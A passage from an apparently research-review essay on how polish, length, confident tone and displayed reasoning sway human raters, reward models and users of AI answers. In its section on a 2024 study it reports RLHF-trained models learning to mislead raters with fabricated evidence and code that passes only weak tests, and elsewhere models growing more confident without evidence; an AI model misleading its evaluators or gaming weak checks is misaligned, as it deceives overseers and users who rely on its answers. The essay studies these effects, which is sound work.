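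Evidence from people supports this explanation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave people and models the same problems, which asked for the best explanation of some facts, and compared the time people took with the length of the models' reasoning. Models tended to produce longer reasoning on problems that took people longer, even after adjusting for problem length.

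These studies measured tokens rather than the time users wait. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports stopwatch times for AI models reading eye-test charts. Grok typically took 8 seconds in its fast mode and got 64.1% right, compared with 85 seconds and 96.6% in its thinking mode. GPT got 97.0% right in 70 seconds in its fast mode, and did slightly worse in its thinking mode (93.3% in 104 seconds). The times include the operators' handling, so they overstate how long the models took.

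Slower models are not always better, even on average. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how individual people had answered a survey, thinking modes took 3 to 21 times as long but changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Warner and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 slightly outscored GLM 4.7, an open model that used more than five times as many tokens. The Ministral models did worse after being trained to reason.

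### When extra thinking doesn't help

Difficulty can't be the whole reason why long answers are more often wrong. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a result from Hassid and colleagues on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On 72% of the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong than the shorter ones. The problem was the same each time, so something about the attempt must have mattered. The model may keep going after it makes a mistake, which would make its wrong answers longer.

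*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models 16 times on each question and estimated how accurate their answers would have been if they had stopped earlier. On graduate-level science questions, final accuracy was 17 percentage points below its peak, compared with 2 points on a set of mathematics problems. Part of such a gap is expected, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. A user also couldn't have known when to stop the model.

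Asking a model to think harder still tends to help on average, but the gains are uneven. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models on the same tasks at different effort settings. The model Inkling solved 16 more science questions overall at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed five that it had solved at low effort. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 computer tasks at its high setting and 73 at the next one up, though it ran only once at each setting, so the drop may be due to chance. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

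Extra thinking may help least when the model doesn't know a fact, because reasoning can't supply it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that models attempted more questions when they thought for longer, and so made up more answers. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from saying something happened "maybe in 2005" to being "fairly sure" of it, without finding any new evidence. A user could then wait longer and get a more confident answer, but neither would mean that the answer was right.

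### What different readers can infer

A person comparing two models on the same question has some reason to favour the slower one if it spent the time reasoning. The question is equally hard for both, so the difference in time is some evidence about the models, but it is weak because the person can't see what caused the wait. Testing the models on many questions with known answers would give much better evidence.

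Polish gives someone comparing two AI models little help unless one writes noticeably worse than the other. It is more useful for judging a person, as long as the reader knows that the person being judged wrote the text.

For someone who always uses the same model, an answer that takes much longer than usual at the same setting is more likely to be wrong, because the question was probably hard for the model. In the prediction experiments by Efendić and colleagues, people often took slowness on a hard task as a sign of a better answer. Chatbot users who do the same may put more trust in the answers that most need checking.

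## Do polish and assurance change preference labels and the models trained on them?

Raters miss more mistakes in answers that sound confident, and voters on chatbot arenas tend to choose longer answers. Training can turn a mild preference like this into a strong tendency in the model, because style is usually easier to improve than accuracy. It is less clear how much of the preference is a mistake, since many people find a fuller or tidier answer more useful.

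### Errors in assertive answers

In an early demonstration, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write product descriptions, how-to guides and news summaries. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for very simple or very technical language, and some answers had no extra instruction. Crowd workers marked each answer for several kinds of error, with guidelines telling them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

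| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, and fewer in assertive answers, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowd workers marked about one error for every five the researchers found in ordinary answers, and about one for every eleven in assertive answers. Technical language made little difference to what they marked, so an assertive or cautious tone seems to have influenced them more.

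The researchers' counts are the weak point. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so tone was not the only thing that changed. But to justify the crowd workers' marks, assertive answers would have had to contain about half as many errors as ordinary ones, and the researchers' counts give no evidence that they did.

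Another part of the study suggests how such mistakes arise. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less accurate than the others, and under the guidelines raters were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in them. Their general impression of an answer may have influenced their more specific judgments. Something similar may have happened on compar:IA, where voters more often called a text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

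Accuracy mattered even less when a separate group gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. A developer who trains on such scores is therefore mostly rewarding qualities other than accuracy, even before counting any effect of tone.

The models in this study date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. Today's models make fewer simple mistakes, so the remaining errors may be harder to spot regardless of tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines how newer models, including GPT-4o, express certainty and whether users rely on them, but not whether raters miss errors.

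### What voters reward

Arenas collect enough votes for analysts to estimate how strongly a feature such as length goes with winning. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, usually measured in standard deviations. *γ* is the effect of length on votes after allowing for how well the two models do overall.

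*SciArena* (2025) compares estimates of *γ* from four sites. The SciArena site is an arena for questions about scientific literature, and its first 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers. The last column shows what each estimate implies for two equally rated models when one model's answer is a standard deviation longer than the other's.

| Site | Questions | Effect of length (*γ*) | Chance that the longer answer wins |
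|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | General | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | About images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | Answered with a web search | 0.33 | 58% |
| SciArena | About scientific literature | 0.141 | 54% |

Length mattered least to the researchers voting on SciArena, but their expertise may not be why. The site prompts models to answer in plain text and cleans up the formatting before voting, so its answers look more alike. If they also vary less in length, one standard deviation in length is a smaller difference there than on the other sites.

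Citations can also make an answer look authoritative. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to check whether the web pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims attached to them. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (*γ* = 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). On SciArena, supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones with fewer (−0.154). *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), another analysis of votes on AI search answers, found no sign that voters cared about the quality of the news outlets cited, and answer length remained the main factor.

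Audiences differ in the tone they prefer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the features that predict choices in a set of preference labels without specifying them in advance. They found that Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while annotators for two other datasets disliked them. Visitors to Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An earlier report on the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten simple features, such as the use of several paragraphs and headers, accounted for much of what could be predicted about preferences in each of six datasets.

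### Taste or mistake?

A longer answer may be more useful to someone planning a holiday, and numbered steps to someone following a recipe. Voters who choose those answers aren't making a mistake, and a ranking that marked the answers down would penalize models for being thorough. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that only the person who typed a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Three experts who reviewed 100 votes agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different needs.

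Some of the length effect looks like reasonable taste. On Search Arena it was less than half as strong for simple factual questions (0.156), so voters seem to want detail mainly when the question calls for it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 votes from SciArena. It adjusted for which models wrote the answers, as the original analysis did, and also for citations and how much each answer contained that the other did not. After these adjustments, an answer one standard deviation longer had a 1.2-point lower chance of winning, which is indistinguishable from zero. Having more unique content raised the chance by 4.2 points.

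The researchers on SciArena therefore seem to have rewarded what longer answers contained rather than length itself. Unique content can still be wrong or irrelevant, and the statistical measure doesn't detect either problem. The researchers also tended to choose answers with fewer citations from a wider range of sources, which is hard to explain as a simple preference for answers that look scholarly.

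One way to distinguish taste from error is to ask whether raters would change their minds if they knew more about the answers. Checking every fact wouldn't change a rater's liking for bullet points, but a rater who trusted an answer for its citations would probably reconsider after learning that the cited pages had nothing to do with its claims. By this standard, the votes for answers with irrelevant citations on Search Arena look like mistakes. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits.

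The errors that raters missed in assertive answers are a clearer case, because finding errors was their job. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores followed errors more closely when raters had looked for errors first. This fits the idea that some first impressions change on reflection, though these raters may just have wanted their scores to look consistent.

Researchers can also change the style of an answer while keeping its content as similar as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then had it rewrite each new version to remove the added feature, so that both answers in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the study used the majority judgment.

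People strongly preferred lists. Since the lists said much the same thing as the prose, this is good evidence that people like the format itself. The flattering version won only about half the time. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12). Ordinary votes may therefore overstate how much people like padding and jargon themselves, because answers with more of these often have more substance too. The exaggerated style of the rewrites may also have been easier to notice and discount than a real chatbot's style.

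### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose that a reward model scores answers like this:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{polish}$$

The weight on polish looks modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means a rater choosing between two equally good answers picks the one with an extra unit of polish 57% of the time.

Now suppose that adding a unit of polish takes a tenth of the effort of adding a unit of quality. In training, "effort" roughly means how much the developer has to change the model. One unit of effort then adds either one unit of quality, which raises the reward by 1 point, or ten units of polish, which raise it by 3 points. A training process that only maximizes reward will add only polish as long as these ratios hold.

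In practice, a model soon runs out of ways to add polish, such as headings. Suppose it can gain at most 20 units of polish and the developer has 10 units of effort. The highest-scoring plan puts 2 units of effort into polish, which adds 6 points, and 8 into quality, which adds 8 points. The total is 14 points, compared with 10 if all the effort had gone into quality, so the score is 40% higher even though quality is 20% lower.

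The example also shows why partly correcting the labels may not help. If the weight on polish falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the model's score drops, but polish still adds 1.5 times as much to the score as quality does for the same effort. Training would still add all 20 units of polish before working on quality. That order changes only when the weight falls below 0.1, because a unit of polish takes a tenth of the effort of a unit of quality.

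These results assume that the reward adds the two qualities together with fixed weights, that each unit of improvement takes as much effort as the last until polish can't increase further, and that the model can improve one quality without affecting the other. The last assumption is doubtful, because a model that learns to organize an explanation may also reason more clearly. Developers also usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can change its style. The ratio of three is therefore only an illustration, but features that are easy to improve will receive a disproportionate share of the training whenever the reward includes them.

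There is some evidence that polish affects preference labels and the models trained on them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters chose longer answers slightly more often, and training on human feedback made this bias much larger. It also argues that when developers remove a reward for length, training may shift models towards flattery and confident wording instead.

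Hosking and colleagues looked for the same effect in tone. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores. This training may have increased its assertiveness more than its quality, but the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The correlation could also arise because many unassertive answers were less useful, since models told to sound cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally.

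### Reward models can care more about style than people do

The example so far assumes that the reward model gives polish the same weight as the raters do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by giving their rewritten pairs to four reward models. On average, people had slightly preferred responses with less of the five features, but the reward scores correlated positively with those features (+0.36). Across reward models and AI judges, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

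The training data may partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection that all four reward models had learned from. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, labelers preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, and counting technical words is easier than judging whether an explanation is sound. It may therefore rely on jargon even when the labelers would not.

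Lists were the exception, because the reward models favoured them about as often as people did. Training on those scores would therefore reflect human taste fairly accurately, at least in these pairs. Removing the preference would make the models fit people's wishes less well.

Other research has found that reward models respond to even more trivial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines the influence of paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour the familiar style of particular language models. The effect was small on average, explaining about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, but it ranged from 4% to 16% for individual models.

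*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models more directly, using pairs of Arena answers in which the voter chose one answer over another that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that mostly favors length and headings will fail on these pairs, while one that has learned what voters wanted should do better. The paper also tests for a preference for assertive language regardless of whether the answer is correct.

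Developers sometimes skip reward models and ask a general chatbot to judge answers. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges on the SciArena questions. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, even though length made no reliable difference to the researchers' votes in the same analysis. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, had almost no preference for length. Adding an instruction meant to counter the length bias changed no more than 3% of the judges' decisions.

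### The 2024 study of misled raters

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make raters worse at judging answers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, people judged answers that small language models gave before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

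The table shows the false-positive rate, which is how often raters approved wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Scores from a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
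| Questions about a passage | Scores from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The raters were no less diligent, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

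On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. In programming, training made the code less readable. Wrong programs had fewer reusable parts and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. The programming result shows that wrong programs got past raters' usual checks, but it provides little evidence about polish.

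A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce the reading result. Chandna and colleagues examined the study's code and found that the model was usually given only the first few hundred words of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it.

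Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, full passages for both the model and the reward model, and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human ratings or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

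The original human results still show that people can become much worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to sound convincing, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The faulty set-up reduced the weight on quality in the earlier formula almost to zero, so training rewarded little besides persuasiveness. Something similar could happen without a bug when raters can't check an answer, such as a long legal argument or a summary of a report they haven't read, but this experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be.

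### The writing style of trained chatbots

If training rewards style, chatbots should write differently from the base models they started as. A base model has learned only to continue text, mostly from the web, and developers then give it further training, called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared base models with their post-trained versions.

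Anand and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of each model the same openings of news articles, stories, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program for detecting AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models but only 9.2% of those from base models. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Models wrote all of the text, so the detectors were mostly picking up something that post-training had added.

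That does not show that raters' preferences were responsible. Post-training also includes training on example answers that developers chose or wrote, which could teach the same style. A detector score also doesn't measure polish, since a text can sound unmistakably like AI and still read badly.

Anand and colleagues also found that they could remove much of the style after training. They measured the average difference between the internal activity of the two versions, then subtracted it while the post-trained model was writing. In 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points, and the texts they examined remained relevant and coherent. This suggests that a model can stay on topic without much of the assistant style. They did not test whether readers trusted the altered texts less, or whether those texts were as accurate as the originals.

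### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers can avoid relying on raters' taste by rewarding only results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes a set of tests. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however well it reads. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often than after the other kinds of training.

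How well a checkable reward works depends on the quality of the check. The programming experiment in which the model misled raters already used such a reward, which the model earned by passing two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate human raters, who typically tried only two or three simple cases. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem. More thorough tests are often possible in programming, and they make it harder for a model to earn rewards with code that only looks right.

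Some developers extend this approach to open-ended answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. Rubrics can end up rewarding length again. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include and the rest to things it should avoid. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of the criteria for what to include, and answers grew longer during training.

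Checking only the final result also places no constraint on the explanation. Two solutions to an equation earn the same reward if both reach the right number, even if one is full of unjustified confidence. Many developers also combine checkable rewards with preference training. The makers of Tulu 3, an open model, trained it on preferences before using checkable rewards. It was one of the two models whose assistant style Anand and colleagues could hardly reduce, so the checkable rewards evidently did not remove that style.

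Developers still use human preferences, or a model of them, to train most behavior that has no answer key, including advice, tone, summaries and level of detail. They can't simply replace raters with a test in these areas, because what people like is part of what the model is supposed to learn. Some of this training uses votes from the general public. When compar:IA surveyed people who had asked for its data in October 2025, 32% of the 25 who replied said they used it to train models, according to Termignon and colleagues.

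## Do polished answers lead users to rely on wrong ones?

Long explanations and displayed reasoning make people more confident in AI answers, including wrong ones. There is much less evidence that they change what people do. In the largest experiment on decisions, showing an AI's reasoning made people about four percentage points more likely to follow the AI when they had good reason to overrule it.

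### Measuring reliance

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) describes a UK survey in which 63% to 70% of people said they had at least some trust in what language models told them about health, law, elections and similar subjects. Regular users trusted them most. These figures don't show whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

To measure overreliance, researchers mix correct and incorrect AI answers and record how often people accept each kind. The invented example below shows why they need both rates. The AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and polish makes people 15 percentage points more likely to accept any answer.

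| | Rough answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |

Polish has increased overreliance, because people accept three more wrong answers. But they also accept 12 more right ones, so they may be better off overall, depending on what they would have done instead. If only 40 of the 100 answers were correct, the same change in acceptance rates would lead people to accept six more right answers and nine more wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shows how well people tell them apart, and polish leaves it at 30 points in both cases.

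In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), when advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted more of the correct advice but also resisted less of the incorrect advice.

Counting how often people agree with an AI can overstate reliance, because they might have reached the same answer alone. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, some researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

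$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 200, sees an AI estimate of 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that even people who check an answer can miss the mistake. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly, so when someone accepts a polished wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it or just didn't check.

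### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely AI answers were to be correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which most participants knew little about. The AI models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

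The researchers varied the length of the explanation for 179 of the participants. The long version typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short one 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

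Longer explanations did not help people spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The results were about four times as likely if explanation length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

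The models' probabilities for their answers separated right from wrong much better, at about 75% to 78%, so the explanations failed to convey information that the models had. But people were much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", and they judged answers better when the researchers matched such wording to the model's probability.

Matching the wording to the model's probability improved participants' judgments of the AI, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. Those who doubted the AI's answer still had to work out which of the other three was right. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

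An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), suggests that passages retrieved from other sources can make people overconfident, as AI prose can. People who judged factual claims without help had little confidence. With either kind of help, average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when people were wrong. The retrieved passages made people more confident than an AI's explanation did.

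An experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about behaviour. When answers came with explanations, people thought more highly of them, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that included sources or noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

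That fits poorly with the result for physicians, who resisted wrong advice less often when it had a citation. Citing sources probably protects people only if they open the sources or become suspicious when an answer has none.

### Medical answers

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general chatbot for health information in the past year. Many of them don't know enough to judge the answers.

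In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a mixture of the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without saying who had written them.

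| Who wrote the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers thought the inaccurate AI answers were about as good as the doctors' answers. The small differences in their favour could have arisen by chance, as could all the differences in willingness to follow the advice.

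Polish may be part of the reason. Some of the doctors' replies were hurried and full of typing errors, and readers rated the AI's answers easier to understand (about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0). But Shekar and colleagues did not vary polish separately from content, and they found no reliable difference in length or on a standard readability formula. The "low accuracy" category included answers that three of the four physicians had rated only "maybe". The readers were imagining themselves as patients, so their ratings show what they said they would do about someone else's symptoms.

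Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more reassuring result in *"But it sounded confident"*. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. Depending on the conversation, 62% to 87% of people judged accurate advice to be accurate, while 11% to 36% judged inaccurate advice to be accurate. Trust was about two points lower for inaccurate advice on a seven-point scale. A confident tone made little difference, partly because people thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

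The two studies may disagree because the AI's mistakes were easier to notice in one than in the other. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write deliberately inaccurate advice about common complaints, whereas the mistakes in the other study were ones GPT-3 made when answering real patients. Denecke and Gabarron also judged which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, and did not vary tone and accuracy independently. Even so, more than a third of participants accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of something serious.

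People who use a chatbot for a medical problem may also fail to benefit from good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with advanced models. The participants identified the right conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources of information. Ignoring correct advice could explain this result as much as accepting wrong advice could.

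### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning before or beside the answer. Like polish, this can make an answer look careful whether or not it is correct, and the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But a reader who follows the reasoning may also find a mistake in it.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, recording their predictions in advance. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone had an AI assistant that could get five of the ten right. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw its full reasoning before each answer.

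| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but didn't improve scores. The difference of 0.07 problems was not statistically significant, which alone doesn't show that the two groups performed equally well. But the groups were large enough to show that any benefit was small. Based on the reported averages and spread, the true effect of summaries lies between a loss of about 0.4 problems and a gain of about 0.2.

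People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems, although they thought they had done as well as everyone else. Copying the AI every time would have scored 5 out of 10, so their lower score could mean that they copied it more. In this group, 35% said the AI was their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. But the score doesn't show whether people lost points by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones.

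Something other than the length of the reasoning may have lowered the scores. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid the final answer behind a button until people had seen the reasoning. Either change could have affected the scores, even though both models got the same number of problems right.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) offers a cleaner test of behaviour. In the study, 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired, based on ten past decisions. They made a prediction alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final prediction, earning 7.5 cents for each correct prediction. Some saw no reasoning with the recommendation, some saw one line of argument and some saw three that reached the same conclusion.

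For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same information (ratings of education and experience). People's final predictions agreed with the AI's 88.7% of the time when the AI gave no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. The AI was better at this task than they were, so following it more often helped them slightly.

For the next 20, people also received each candidate's personality rating, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Agreement with the AI fell to 77.3% when people saw no reasoning, but only to 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning.

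The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points for those who saw extensive reasoning. The difference may be partly because people who saw reasoning had done slightly better on the first 20 candidates and so had less to gain. The task was also artificial, since a formula decided who was hired. But the change in agreement is good evidence that displayed reasoning can make people give up their own better judgments.

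The amount of reasoning people saw didn't seem to matter in the hiring experiment, where three lines of argument persuaded them no more than one did. But a longer explanation did make Steyvers's participants more confident.

The timing of the reasoning may not matter much either, although the evidence is weak. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions. Those who saw the reasoning at once accepted 89% of the answers, those who saw it after a short delay accepted 95%, and those who could see it only on request accepted 88%. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points.

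Tone had a clearer effect in the same experiment. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt. The sentence contained no evidence about the question, so people were responding to its tone.

Some displays contain no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change or a difficult feeling. Before replying, some versions displayed a statement of intent for five seconds, such as a promise to rely on evidence-based strategies. People found the chatbot competent and trustworthy when it stressed expertise, but it seemed to be making little effort when it displayed nothing. The travel site likewise seemed more valuable when it showed its searches. Cox and colleagues measured impressions, so it is unclear whether people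 were more likely to take the advice.

### Fluent fabrications

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can spot invented facts in good prose. They wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were true, while others included invented facts, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty", in the same scholarly style. The 81 participants, none of whom claimed expertise in these subjects, rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10.

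Without any label, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers could not tell true text from fabrications. One participant explained that the texts sounded "believable and well written".

The result doesn't show that readers rated the two equally. A difference of 0.5 points with that *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 points in favour of the true text to about 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications. Readers may have had a slight ability to spot the fabrications, or they may have found them more convincing than the truth.

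The texts also differed in subject. All the unlabelled true text was about quantum computing, and all the unlabelled fabrications were about silk or matcha. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe, this difference could have hidden an ability to spot the fabrications. The study also had no clumsily written versions, so its results can't be used to measure how much the good prose contributed.

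Zhang and colleagues also tested a panel showing how many of a text's claims had evidence, such as "5/5", a measure they call *provenance density*. With the panel, true text averaged 8.08 and fabrications 3.93, a gap that subject matter could hardly explain. But the researchers had set the panel to be right every time. An automatic version they built, tested on 200 AI answers, scored a correct answer above a wrong one only about 54% of the time. A panel that unreliable could give users another reason to trust a wrong answer.

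### Labels, recognizable prose and visible mistakes

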